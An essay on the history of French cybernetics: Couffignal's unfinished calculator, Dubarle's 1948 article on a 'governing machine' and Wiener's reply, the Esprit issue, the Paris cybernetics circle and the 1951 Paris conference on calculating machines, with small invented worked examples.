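# Louis Couffignal, Norbert Wiener and the French reception of cybernetics

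## Couffignal's meetings with Wiener and the machine he designed

Louis Couffignal (1902–1966) was a French mathematician who specialised in calculating machines and, after the Second World War, ran France's first public laboratory for digital calculation. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who in 1948 gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The subject quickly found an audience in France, where Couffignal became one of its leading figures. He had met Wiener in 1946 and again in 1947. In those years he was designing a large electronic calculator for the French state on principles of his own, but he never finished the machine.

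The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* gives the example of a steam engine's governor, which has weights that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. Engineers had used such devices for generations, and James Clerk Maxwell published the mathematics of the governor in 1868. Wiener extended the same description to living bodies. During the war he worked on an electronic device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft and fire at it without human help. He had trouble making it work, but according to Barbara, in *La place de la neurophysiologie dans les débuts de l'intelligence artificielle*, he drew from this work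 an account of intelligent behaviour that applied equally to machines and animals, and from 1942 he was discussing it with neurophysiologists.

French authors had some trouble translating "control". Johnson (2014) points out in *'French' Cybernetics* that the French *contrôle* usually means checking something afterwards, whereas Wiener meant directing it. French writers therefore divided the meaning of his word among *commande* (giving the order), *asservissement* (subordinating one mechanism to another) and *régulation*.

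### The wartime talks with Lapicque

Couffignal was comparing machines with living things well before he met Wiener. His 1938 doctoral thesis already called for "the analogues of comparative anatomy and physiology" in the study of calculating machines. In occupied Paris, he began talking with the physiologist Louis Lapicque (1866–1952), a Sorbonne professor who had published an early model of the nerve cell in 1907. The two men often ran into each other at the Office des inventions, and according to Barbara (2007), in *Alfred Fessard*, Lapicque initiated their discussions in 1942. By Barbara's count in *French neurophysiology between East and West*, they met more than thirty times in the year before Lapicque published *La machine nerveuse* (1943), a book on the nervous system as a machine.

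They talked about the cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Its tissue lies in regular parallel folds, and some calculating machines have parts in regular parallel rows, which raised the question of whether the two also work alike. Lapicque pictured the cerebellum as a relay station where higher centres switch nerve paths as a signalman switches railway points, and he hoped for a model that would explain how people learn movements.

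Historians disagree about what came of Couffignal's talks with Lapicque. Brock (2021), in *Thinking about Machines and Thinking*, writes that the two men "found a common vision" of deep analogies between human thought and calculating machinery. As evidence, Brock quotes a passage from Lapicque's book suggesting that a calculating machine or an automatic telephone relay might help to explain some processes of the cerebellum. Barbara reports nearly the opposite, that Couffignal and Lapicque considered superficial structural similarities uninteresting and saw no solid theoretical basis for functional ones. Couffignal himself told a colloquium at Royaumont in 1962 that the talks had produced no result because the resemblance was merely structural.

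Both readings draw on the same pages. Brock's footnote for the common vision cites Barbara's essay, which contains Lapicque's hopeful passage and, in the next paragraph, Couffignal's admission of failure. Barbara's version looks stronger because it rests on one participant's word, and because the physiologist Paul Chauchard, a pupil of Lapicque, wrote in 1950 that Lapicque had come to the same conclusion. But Couffignal was speaking twenty years later, and he presumably expected something from the meetings if he went to thirty of them. Most likely the two men began hopeful and later gave up the comparison. Whichever historian is right, Couffignal had put the question to a physiologist some four years before he met Wiener.

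### The American tour and Wiener's visit to France

In 1946 the CNRS, France's national research body, founded a calculation centre in Paris, the Institut Blaise Pascal. Société informatique de France (2019) credits the initiative to Joseph Pérès, professor of mechanics at the Paris science faculty, who brought two teams together. Lucien Malavard led the work on analogue calculation, in which physical quantities such as voltages stand for numbers, and Couffignal led the work on digital calculation. Couffignal's laboratory started with desk calculators that the French had confiscated from the Germans.

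That same year Léon Brillouin, a French physicist living in New York, arranged for Couffignal and Pérès to tour the main American computer projects. According to Brock, Couffignal studied ENIAC, a newly completed all-electronic computer, in Philadelphia, learned at Princeton of the machine John von Neumann was planning for the Institute for Advanced Study, saw Howard Aiken's electromechanical computers at Harvard, and met Wiener at MIT.

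Wiener came to France in the spring of 1947 for a congress on harmonic analysis in Nancy and stayed for some time. Brock says Wiener met Couffignal and Lapicque in Paris that year. Barbara dates the meeting only to shortly after the American tour, and says Wiener also saw the neurophysiologist Alfred Fessard.

The best-recorded encounter of Wiener's stay was with Enrique Freymann, who ran the Paris publishing house Hermann. Over lunch, Wiener described to him the work on control and feedback in machines and organisms. Freymann said he knew of a publisher who might want a book on it, then surprised Wiener by saying he meant himself. Triclot (2010) writes in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener had always refused to write such a survey, but this time he agreed. He wrote it over the summer in Mexico, where he was staying with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and delivered the manuscript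 in the autumn. When MIT's press heard of the book, it tried to recover the rights. The two publishers settled on joint publication in France and the United States on 22 October 1948, with Hermann keeping the international rights. Neither Wiener nor his publisher had expected large sales, but *Cybernetics* was reprinted five times in six months.

The commission also led to the word "cybernetics", because Wiener and his collaborators had no name for their field and the book needed one. According to Johnson, Wiener first considered the Greek *angelos* (messenger) but rejected it because of its association with angels. He then settled on *kubernētēs* (steersman). The field did not yet have this name when Couffignal and Wiener met in 1946 and again in the spring of 1947. Hermann did not publish a French version of the book. The first French translation appeared in 2014, and most French readers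 of the 1940s and 1950s learned of the book's contents from articles and popular accounts.

These contacts show that Couffignal and Wiener knew each other, and that Couffignal had an early view of both the American machines and the American talk about brains. They do not establish that either man influenced the other. Brock writes that Wiener "evidently found a kindred spirit in Couffignal", but "evidently" marks this as a guess, and neither Brock nor Barbara quotes any exchange between the two. The dates also count against a strong claim of influence in either direction, since in 1942 Wiener was talking to neurophysiologists and Couffignal to Lapicque. In the accounts by Triclot, Johnson and Barbara, Couffignal played no part in Freymann's commission.

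### A machine with very little memory

Couffignal's quarrel with American computer design also went back to his thesis. He wrote it under the mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne, and it was the first doctorate in mathematical sciences at the University of Paris on the theory of calculating machines, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Louis Couffignal*, an extract from a study by the historian Girolamo Ramunni. He compared the parts of different machines, roughly as a naturalist compares species, to see how machines developed, and found that they became more powerful by becoming more complicated. He also wanted to build one that worked in binary, writing every number with the digits 0 and 1, which a relay can represent by being off or on.

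In 1939 Couffignal arranged a contract, worth 80,000 francs, to link an accounting machine to a separate calculating machine. Each machine was to send any number to the other's keyboard, and a perforated tape was to control the whole sequence. The war scattered the contractor's equipment. In 1942 Couffignal combined this project with one for a binary device, for which the statisticians of the Institut Poincaré held a grant of 100,000 francs. Maurice Fréchet, the head of the statistical laboratory, gave up the money on condition that the statisticians would have two-thirds of the machine's time.

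What Couffignal saw in America was a step backwards by the standard of the thesis. Von Neumann's machine was a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Such a machine can use simple calculating circuits because it sends the numbers through them repeatedly, but it needs a large memory. Triclot reports that Couffignal came home convinced that the Americans were on the wrong track. He wanted several calculating units working at once, on the model of a calculating office.

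In an office of that kind, someone divided a long calculation into stages, and a roomful of clerks worked through them on desk machines, passing their results along. Couffignal wrote that his machine would replace such a team, and that arranging its parts was above all a problem of the "scientific organisation of work", the practice of dividing and ordering factory tasks for efficiency. He held that the problem of organising a calculation was "essentially the same as that of organizing a factory assembly line".

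Couffignal set out the argument in February 1948 in the popular science magazine *Atomes*. He conceded that memory was a hard problem and that no technician yet had a good solution. But he argued that a machine could often do without electronic memory by recording intermediate results on tape in the order the calculation would need them. The tape could then be the same kind that carried the initial data, and the parts could be much less delicate. Because the machine could carry out different phases of the calculation simultaneously, it would be at least as fast as the American ones.

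He was right about the state of memory technology at the time. The Manchester prototype, which Triclot says was probably the first true computer to work, first ran in June 1948, four months after he wrote.

### One calculation done two ways

An invented example shows what the design gains and what it gives up. Suppose the task is to tabulate (x + 2)(x + 5) for every whole number x from 1 to 1,000. A stored-program computer with one calculating unit would hold instructions like these in its memory:

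1. Add 2 to x and store the result in cell A.
2. Add 5 to x and store the result in cell B.
3. Multiply A by B and print the product.
4. Increase x by 1. If x is now 1,000 or less, go back to instruction 1; otherwise stop.

An assembly line has two adders and a multiplier, and a tape feeds in the values of x. The adders process the next value while the multiplier is still processing the current one.

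| Beat | First adder | Second adder | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 | idle |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 × 8 = 40 |

If every operation takes one beat, the single unit takes 3,000 beats to compute the sums and products of the whole table, while the line takes 1,001 but uses three calculating units.

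The machine uses the tape when it has to finish all the additions before it can start multiplying. It records the sums as 3, 6, 4, 7, 5, 8 and so on. The multiplier then reads the tape once from beginning to end, taking the numbers in pairs, and never has to search for one. This works because whoever plans the calculation knows beforehand what order the numbers will be needed in.

Often nobody can know in advance how many times a calculation must be repeated. An old method for finding a square root starts from a guess, divides the number by the guess, and averages the guess and the result to get the next guess. Starting from 1, it gives the root of 2 correct to four decimals after three rounds (1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142), but the root of 100 takes seven. A stored-program computer handles this with a conditional branch, an instruction that leads to one step or another depending on a result, like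 the "if" in the fourth instruction above. The computer compares the new guess with the old one and repeats the calculation only if they still differ.

Couffignal's machine had no conditional branches and no stored program, which is why Triclot refuses to call it a computer. For a table of square roots, it had to run seven rounds for every number or stop so that a person could check the result, which was merely wasteful. The problem was more serious when the result of one step decided which formula came next, because the order in which results would be needed was then unknown and the tape could not replace a memory. Couffignal claimed only that the tape would serve "in a very large number of cases". The machine copied the division of labour in a human office, but it had no equivalent of the clerk who could see when the figures had settled.

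This may not have looked like much of a loss for the work he had in mind. He thought of a computing centre as a place for making tables and charts for rapid approximate calculation, and one of the first jobs he foresaw for his machine was the accounts of the postal cheque service. Such work is long, repetitive and predictable. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, he failed to see that electronic speed had changed the problem completely. When one unit can do thousands of additions a second, it hardly matters that the table above takes 3,000 beats, so saving beats no longer justifies the extra units, and a machine that can turn to any problem is worth more.

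### The pilot machine and its end

On 6 May 1947, the same spring as Wiener's visit, Pérès proposed to the board of the CNRS that it contract with the Logabax company to design and build a universal computing machine. Nearly four years and millions of francs later, the laboratory had a small pilot machine. The conference programme in the Computer History Museum's collection (2021) lists its presentation at the Institut Blaise Pascal on 8 January 1951.

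Accounts differ on how well the machine ran. Brock writes that it could calculate square roots and sines. This is possible without conditional branches, since some methods take a fixed number of steps for each digit. The French heritage record, PATSTEC's *Actes de colloque*, states that the prototype, since restored by the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, never worked properly. Both accounts may be true if the trial machine sometimes managed a few functions. The programme shows only that Couffignal presented it.

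Logabax went bankrupt in 1952 and the project stopped. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* (Carpenter, 2018) records that the institute received an Elliott 402, a British machine, in 1955. It was an ordinary stored-program computer with magnetic drum memory, the kind of machine Couffignal had set out to make unnecessary. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, the director of the CNRS abolished Couffignal's post in 1957, while Brock says he was dismissed in 1959.

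The bankruptcy explains why the work ended in 1952, but not why five years had produced only a pilot. Mounier-Kuhn (1989), in *The Institut Blaise-Pascal (1946-1969) from Couffignal's Machine to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the calculator as "based on a very particular design". Ramunni puts much of the blame on the CNRS, which seems to have relied more on Couffignal's reputation than on any examination of his plan when it chose him, and then did not check his progress regularly. French scientists who needed a computer waited for his, and when it failed to appear they bought commercial machines, mostly foreign. By 1951, Carpenter notes, the engineer F.-H. Raymond was already working on a French alternative, a machine of von Neumann's type, at his own company, the Société d'Électronique et d'Automatisme.

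The failed machine was only loosely linked to Couffignal's interest in brains, although Brock traces its design to the same analogical thinking that led Couffignal, Lapicque and Wiener to compare minds with mechanisms. The "comparative anatomy" in Couffignal's thesis compares machines with one another, and he modelled the calculator's parts on an office. The American design was more closely connected with the nerve cell. Triclot traces von Neumann's logical scheme partly to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 how networks of simplified neurons could carry out logical operations. Couffignal had not taken his own design from the brain, so he could share Wiener's interest in brains and machines and still reject the American computer.

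## Dubarle's 1948 article on a governing machine and the replies to it

Dominique Dubarle's article on cybernetics, "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"), appeared on page 3 of the Paris daily *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican friar who had trained in mathematical logic and the philosophy of science, as Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* records. His article mentioned the accounts of the postal cheque service, which were also one of the first jobs Couffignal foresaw for his calculator. Wiener's *Cybernetics* had been on sale for less than ten weeks, and only in English. Triclot counts the article among the very first reactions to the book in the general press anywhere; *Time* magazine had covered the book one day earlier.

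Dubarle asked whether a machine might one day take over the decisions of a state. Later readers have mostly remembered the alarm in his answer. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to modern technology, reprints the article as an early warning of rule by machines. Pontoizeau (2016), in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, calls it "virulent". Neither description fits the first two-thirds of the article, where Dubarle calls *Cybernetics* "an extraordinary book" and says the new calculators are probably more important than the atomic bomb.

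### Five machines

Dubarle began with the speed of the American calculators, which covered more than 100 square metres of floor and could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell takes to land. A skilled human calculator needed at least two days. He wrote that the machines were only one kind in a larger family, and he listed five other kinds, some already possible and some still to come.

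| Kind of machine | Dubarle's example | Origin, according to Triclot |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a missing sense | Turns printed text into sound for a blind reader | Wiener |
| Sorting information | Compiles a bibliography on any question from all the world's libraries | Couffignal |
| Forecasting | Predicts where an aircraft under fire will most probably be | Wiener |
| Managing a service | Runs a postal cheque centre and later, perhaps, a bank | Couffignal |
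| Playing | Plays chess better than an average player and never misses a mate in three | Wiener |

All of these machines collect data, work methodically on a set problem until they solve it, and carry out the solution if necessary. Dubarle called them machines for gathering and processing information, and added that their results could be decisions as well as knowledge. By including decisions, he put a gun director and a post office in the same class as a ministry, which prepared for his discussion of politics.

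Triclot finds this description remarkably early, given that hardly any true computers existed in 1948. He also notes that it lacks the idea of a universal machine that can do any of these jobs if given the right program. Dubarle came close only in a parenthetical remark that a calculator could change its own wiring in mid-calculation. Otherwise he thought of a separate machine for each job, including governing.

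Dubarle also compared the calculator's relays to synapses and its local control circuits to nerve ganglia. He thought the parallel held for function as well as structure. A fault in the program could drive the machine into "a veritable madness" of absurd work. Couffignal's talks with Lapicque had started from a similar comparison and, by Couffignal's account, had produced no results.

### The state as a player

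Dubarle wrote that we can dream of a time when a governing machine would make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual institutions, "for good or ill, who knows?" He first imagined a machine that would collect information on production and the market, then work out how things would most probably develop, given people's average psychology and the measures available at that moment. He then imagined a larger apparatus that would cover all political decisions, either for one state among many or for a single government of the whole planet. He thought a single world government looked much the simpler case.

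The existing calculators worked on exact figures, but nobody has exact figures for what people will do, so the governing machine would have to work with probabilities. Dubarle thought this made the task much harder but still possible, and he offered two of his five machines as proof. The anti-aircraft predictor showed that a machine could forecast the behaviour of a pilot who knows he is being shot at. The chess machine showed that a machine could find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. But both examples involve much narrower problems than governing. A pilot under fire has a few seconds and an aircraft that can turn only so fast, and chess has two players and fixed rules.

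Dubarle knew that government differs from chess. He borrowed John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other players choose, and described government as a game with many players, a great deal of data and incompletely fixed rules. The machine would make the state "le meneur le plus avisé", the shrewdest leader of play at every level, and also the only coordinator of all the partial decisions. Wiener's familiar English translation, "best-informed player", is narrower. With these advantages the state could force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, just by playing and without violence from outside the game.

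In a hypothetical case, a grain merchant holds back his stock in the hope of a higher price. A state that knows what is in every granary and has forecast his decision releases its own reserves that same week. The price falls, and the merchant must sell on the plan's terms or go bankrupt, although nobody has threatened him.

Dubarle commented that lovers of the "meilleur des mondes" had plenty to dream about. The phrase is the French title of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and the article ran under a line with the question of whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create such a world. Dubarle often expressed both fascination with the machine and fear of it in the same paragraph.

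### When people react to the forecast

Dubarle wrote that the machine was, "perhaps fortunately", not for the very near future. One obstacle was the volume of information it would have to collect and process quickly. A deeper one was keeping its forecasts stable. In human affairs the rules change during play, partly because the game creates new situations and partly because the players react to each result. He cited the American presidential election of November 1948, which Harry Truman won although the Gallup poll had pointed to his opponent. The example fits his argument only loosely, since a poll can also fail because pollsters ask the wrong people or stop asking too soon.

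An invented election isolates the effect of people's reactions. Suppose a candidate would win 0.55 of the vote if the published forecast showed an even race. When the forecast puts her ahead, some supporters stay at home and some opponents make a point of voting. If *f* is the forecast, her actual share is

0.55 − *k*(*f* − 0.5),

where *k* measures how strongly voters react. The forecaster starts with 0.55 and after that simply publishes the last result as the next forecast.

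| | Weak reaction (*k* = 0.3) | Strong reaction (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| First vote | 0.535 | 0.475 |
| Second vote | 0.540 | 0.588 |
| Third vote | 0.538 | 0.419 |
| Fourth vote | 0.539 | 0.672 |

With the weak reaction, the forecasts settle near 0.538 and become reliable. With the strong one, they alternate between victory and defeat in growing swings. By the eighth vote, the formula gives the candidate more than 100% of the electorate, so it no longer describes an election. This happens because each round multiplies the distance from the steady value by *k* and reverses its direction, so the error shrinks if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

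Even with the strong reaction, a published forecast of 0.52 would come true, and a forecaster who knew the formula could calculate it. Dubarle's objection still applies to a machine that could do this, because the rules of his game change over time. The value of *k* that the machine worked out from one election may be wrong by the next, possibly because people have noticed what the machine is doing.

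As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions could stabilise the forecasts. Most of the players might be unaware enough of what was going on that knowing players would exploit them, and could even organise a way of paralysing the awareness of the masses. Or, for the sake of a stable game, people might be willing to leave matters to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. In the invented election both conditions lower *k*, because voters who never hear of the forecast cannot react to it, and voters who have decided to trust the leaders do not try to upset it. At *k* = 0 the candidate gets 0.55 whatever anyone predicts.

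The most original part of the article is Dubarle's argument that people must already be submissive before a governing machine can forecast what they will do. He therefore feared a world city that could keep the masses statistically happy only through deliberate, self-aware "primitive injustice". He thought any lucid soul would find it worse than hell, and said that the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* was a pleasant joke by comparison. The other possibility he saw for the century was endless turbulence, which he did not recommend either. His only practical proposal was that the cybernetics teams should take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher curious about these matters, as Dubarle himself was.

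### Wiener's reply

Wiener's *Cybernetics* had given Dubarle some reason for alarm. In it Wiener, writing in 1947, saw only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener (1950) answered Dubarle in a second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, written for general readers. He called the article "very penetrating" and quoted it for about two pages. His translation is rough. It omits "economic phenomena" from the processes a machine might direct, and it turns Dubarle's *mesures*, which Triclot understands as government policies, into measurable quantities.

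In the book, the quotation follows a discussion of chess. Wiener had suggested a machine that would examine every possibility two moves ahead and choose the most favourable position. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories had improved the scheme and suggested that it might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations. Wiener took this suggestion very seriously, because von Neumann's game theory had already made an impression in Washington. He described Dubarle's governing machine as the chess player "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

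Wiener feared that one group of people would use machines like the one Dubarle described to increase its control over everyone else. Political leaders might even do without the machines and manage their populations through techniques just as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility. He did not think the machine would rule anybody by itself, because he considered it far too crude to show even a thousandth of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being.

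Wiener also thought the machine could not take in the enormous range of probability in human affairs. It could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, when differences between individuals had all but vanished. His objection was that people vary too much for the machine to handle, whereas Dubarle's was that they react to its forecasts. Identical voters could still make the forecasts in the table swing wildly if they all reacted strongly.

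Wiener and Dubarle were closer on the source of the danger than Wiener's wording suggests. Dubarle had never claimed that the machine would act on its own. Both of his stabilising conditions involve people: one requires knowing players who exploit the rest, and the other requires leaders to whom the rest defer. Wiener mostly agreed with Dubarle and said he was "quite right" to want anthropologists and philosophers involved, although Pontoizeau presents the exchange as a lively debate between the founder of cybernetics and a theologian who challenged him.

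Wiener went further, claiming that a governing machine of a kind already existed. Both sides in the Cold War, he wrote, were applying game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda, and the Russians had apparently added the players' fatigue to the calculation. He meant a mechanical technique and the machine-like group of men who used it, not a single machine making policy in either country. He gave little support for this claim. He admitted that his evidence about the Russians was "rather in deed than in words", and he did not name the deeds.

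Wiener's warning about responsibility does not depend on that claim. He held that anyone who hands a choice to a machine remains responsible for the result, whether or not the machine can learn. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, and Wiener compared it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money by having his son die at work, for which the father receives compensation. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because it need not make the decisions its owners would have made, or ones they could accept.

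Wiener then applied the same reasoning to organisations. He argued that when people serve as cogs and levers, it makes little difference that they are flesh and blood. In his view, government bureaus, armies, corporations and large laboratories are also machines to which people hand over their decisions, and they too will give wrong answers to anyone who asks the wrong questions.

All this comes from the second edition of 1954, which is milder than the first. Pinto (2023), in *Il governo cibernetico*, finds the Dubarle quotation on pages 207 to 209 of the 1950 edition. Pinto also quotes, in Italian, a sentence in which Wiener uses the words "clear and terrible" for the steps that lead from his chess player, through Shannon's work and the use of computers in war, to Dubarle's gigantic state machine. That sentence is missing from the corresponding pages of the 1954 edition, presumably because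 Wiener cut it. This would match the other changes described by Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint. In 1950 Wiener had announced the whole book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", while in 1954 he organised it around the place of probability in modern science. Heims regretted the loss of the earlier version's bluntness. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, the French translation came out in 1952, so its readers had the angrier first version.

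### The *Esprit* issue of September 1950

By then the subject had moved from the newspapers to the intellectual reviews. In September 1950 *Esprit*, a monthly shaped by the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, became the first French review to devote an issue to cybernetics, titled "Machines à penser" ("Thinking machines"). A notice in the Chilean review *Atenea*, *Las maquinas que piensan*, picked out four of its essays. Albert Béguin, who had just succeeded Mounier as editor, wrote on "the age of robots", Dubarle on scientific ideas and human affairs, and Paul Chauchard, Lapicque's pupil, on the physiology of artificial brains. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who introduced game theory to France, contributed some "cybernetic ramblings" that traced the word "cybernetics" back to a passage in Plato's *Gorgias*. In that passage, the steersman's art saves souls, bodies and goods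 but remains humble.

The Chilean notice defines cybernetics as the science "of government, of communications and of control" in machines, animals, people and societies. Wiener's subtitle had mentioned only control and communication in the animal and the machine. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* for the science of government in 1834, though Wiener did not know this when he chose the word. Triclot thinks the older meaning made it easier for French readers to treat cybernetics as a science of management and action.

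Béguin's editorial started from Dubarle's 1948 article but took up only its fears. In the passages Triclot quotes, Béguin warned of an "inhuman city", a world out of Kafka whose one joy would be to see everything working properly. He was attacking technocracy, rule by technical experts who judge policy by measurable efficiency. He described a "race of technocrats" whose hidden creed stood above all political forms and ideas, and who claimed to lead societies by statistics alone. Béguin was the literary executor of the novelist Georges Bernanos, and the editorial's title echoes Bernanos's polemic *La France contre les robots*.

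A few pages later Dubarle was much calmer. He wrote that some books and articles had led educated readers to think that science was about to make the government of human communities rational at last. His own article was one of these, though he did not say so. He thought the resources for scientifically effective government had "almost not begun to exist", and that there was still time to think about it.

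Triclot sees this as a retreat in which Dubarle, Guilbaud and Chauchard left the politics to Béguin and returned to what mathematics could actually do with human affairs. The tone certainly changed, but Dubarle had already said in 1948 that the machine was a long way off. He dropped the vision, both the dream of replacing poor politicians and the horror of what might follow.

His calmer new position does not really answer Béguin. Nobody can build a machine that forecasts and decides for a whole society, which matters a great deal if such a machine is the danger. But officials who recognise no law except measurable efficiency can do harm with bad statistics and no machine. Wiener had made nearly the same point about bureaus and corporations.

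### Couffignal's office and Dubarle's state

Triclot connects this political fantasy with Couffignal's calculator and its office-like plan. He argues that Dubarle's governing machine expresses on a world scale what Couffignal's machine was already doing on a small scale, and that in both cases calculation is part of management. Pinto repeats the argument with approval but adds no new evidence.

Dubarle probably read Couffignal. The best evidence is Dubarle's list of five machines. Triclot traces the reading machine, the aircraft predictor and the chess player to Wiener's book, and the automatic bibliography and the administrative machines to Couffignal's article of February 1948 in *Atomes*. The link to Couffignal is convincing because both writers mention postal cheques, an odd example for them to choose independently. But Dubarle never names Couffignal in his article, and the calculators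 he describes are American.

The list is weaker evidence for the larger thesis, because Dubarle did not use Couffignal's two examples when he argued that a governing machine was possible. He relied on the predictor and the chess player, both from Wiener, and on von Neumann's theory of games. The calculator he described in detail also stores partial results in memory until they are needed, whereas Couffignal hoped to do largely without electronic memory.

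A further difficulty, which Triclot does not raise, is that Couffignal's machine could not choose its next step from a result, while Dubarle's whole problem was that in government the rules change with the results. A machine built to Couffignal's plan could have handled the postal cheques, but it would have been particularly bad for governing. The two machines are alike in the general idea of calculation as administration, but hardly in their design.

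Couffignal had proposed that a calculator might keep accounts. Dubarle borrowed this example and extended it to a state that leaves its citizens a choice between ruin and following the plan, but the borrowing does not make Couffignal a supporter of the governing machine.

Triclot has better evidence for the looser claim that people in France came to understand computers largely as tools for running organisations, and that Dubarle belonged to the circles where this happened. In the early 1960s Dubarle served on the terminology commission of the French society for operational research, a field that uses mathematics to plan the work of armies, firms and public services. He also attended Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems.

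## The Cercle d'études cybernétiques and the 1951 Paris conference

Dubarle, Guilbaud and Couffignal all belonged to the same Paris society, the Cercle d'études cybernétiques (cybernetics study circle). Robert Vallée (1922–2017), a young engineer from the École polytechnique, founded it. Vallée (2006), in *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, his review of a biography of Wiener, recalls that the Nobel laureate physicist Louis de Broglie was honorary president. Mouyssinat (2019), in *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle*, adds that Wiener was patron, and says that de Broglie created the circle at Vallée's prompting. Vallée's own version is more likely, since honorary presidents seldom found the societies they preside over.

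Historians also disagree about when the circle was founded. Johnson gives 1949, as does Le Roux (2018) in *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)*. Mouyssinat gives 1950, as does the biography that Vallée reviewed. Vallée quoted the biography's date without correcting it, although he added details of his own. The case for 1949 is stronger, because Le Roux wrote a whole book on French cybernetics and printed the circle's papers in an appendix, *Documents relatifs au Cercle d'études cybernétiques*. Vallée was writing more than fifty years later and may not have checked the year. Perhaps a few friends began meeting in 1949 and the circle acquired its officers in 1950.

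Johnson counts fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. In *Norbert Wiener in the Early 1950s* (1994), Vallée mentions meeting Wiener in Paris in 1951 and again in 1953. If they had not met before the 1951 meeting, Wiener either became patron by letter or did so later than Mouyssinat says.

The circle's known members had very different occupations. Pierre de Latil was a science journalist, Albert Ducrocq was an electronics specialist who also wrote popular science, and Benoît Mandelbrot, later famous for fractals, was an engineer at Philips. Couffignal is recorded as a member, but neither Vallée nor Johnson mentions any lecture he gave or office he held there.

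Membership also does not show that Couffignal agreed with the others. Le Roux's *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* (2009) compares three members who each had a general theory of machines. The architect Jacques Lafitte had published a "mechanology" in 1932, modelled on biological evolution. Couffignal's "mechanical analysis" of 1938 studied what the parts of a machine do, and the mathematician Jacques Riguet was working on an algebraic theory. The three theories were never combined, as Le Roux's title indicates. De Latil held that calculating machines did not belong to cybernetics proper, which would have excluded most of Couffignal's work.

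### Six days in January

Couffignal's part in the conference "Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine" ("Calculating machines and human thought") is much better documented. The conference met in Paris from 8 to 13 January 1951 with the support of the CNRS and some money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951), the bundle of papers given to participants, lists Joseph Pérès as president of the organising committee and Couffignal second, but historians agree that Couffignal was the real organiser. His work as an inspector of technical education shows in the arrangements. One vocational school printed the documents, another made their covers, and the state hotel school served the closing banquet.

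The conference had 38 papers in three parts, each lasting two days. De Broglie chaired the first part, on new calculating machines, and the engineer Albert Caquot chaired the second, on mathematical problems suited to these machines. Lapicque chaired the third, on machines, logic and the nervous system.

Alwin Walther, a mathematician from Darmstadt and the only German present, counted 259 people from eleven countries on the members' list, 184 of them French. Mouyssinat, who owns a copy of the proceedings, gives 268. Latecomers probably explain the difference. Carpenter finds a Yugoslav delegation among the participants, but Walther's tally includes no Yugoslavs.

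Mouyssinat counts ten women at the conference, and the CNRS list supports his count. In the IEEE Spectrum version of his essay, *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds*, Brock concludes from the banquet notice, which invited "ladies accompanying the members", that only men attended. Five of the ten women were *calculatrices*, skilled operators of calculating machines at the Institut Blaise Pascal. Two more worked at the institute, and the others included a geophysicist. Six of the nine members of the organising committee were women, and three of them ran the secretariat.

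The list of participants proves only who registered. The organisers provided a common lunch from Monday to Friday so that members would get to know one another, but nobody recorded who sat with whom. Photographs are better evidence of who met. One shows Couffignal with Howard Aiken of Harvard, and another shows Wiener with Warren McCulloch and the two leading British cyberneticists, Ross Ashby and Grey Walter. Wiener and McCulloch broke off their friendship later that year.

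Of the circle's members, Vallée, Mandelbrot and de Latil were on the list, as was de Broglie, but Dubarle, Guilbaud and Ducrocq were not. Those three may still have come for an afternoon, because any member could have a guest invited to a single session.

### The pilot machine and its rivals

On the first afternoon the participants went to the Institut Blaise Pascal, where Couffignal and Paul Angelle, an engineer from Logabax, presented the pilot machine. Couffignal showed circuit diagrams of the planned calculator. His assistant Jean Peltier told the conference that such machines could divide or extract a square root in about the time they took to do one multiplication.

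The visitors could compare Couffignal's machine with others that were already running. Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn of Manchester described the prototype that had run in June 1948. According to their abstract, it could go to a different instruction depending on the sign of a number, which Couffignal's design could not do. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge reported on more than a year of running EDSAC, a stored-program computer, and on the tape library from which its users took ready-made pieces of program. Carpenter notes that the proceedings contain no discussion of Wilkes's talk.

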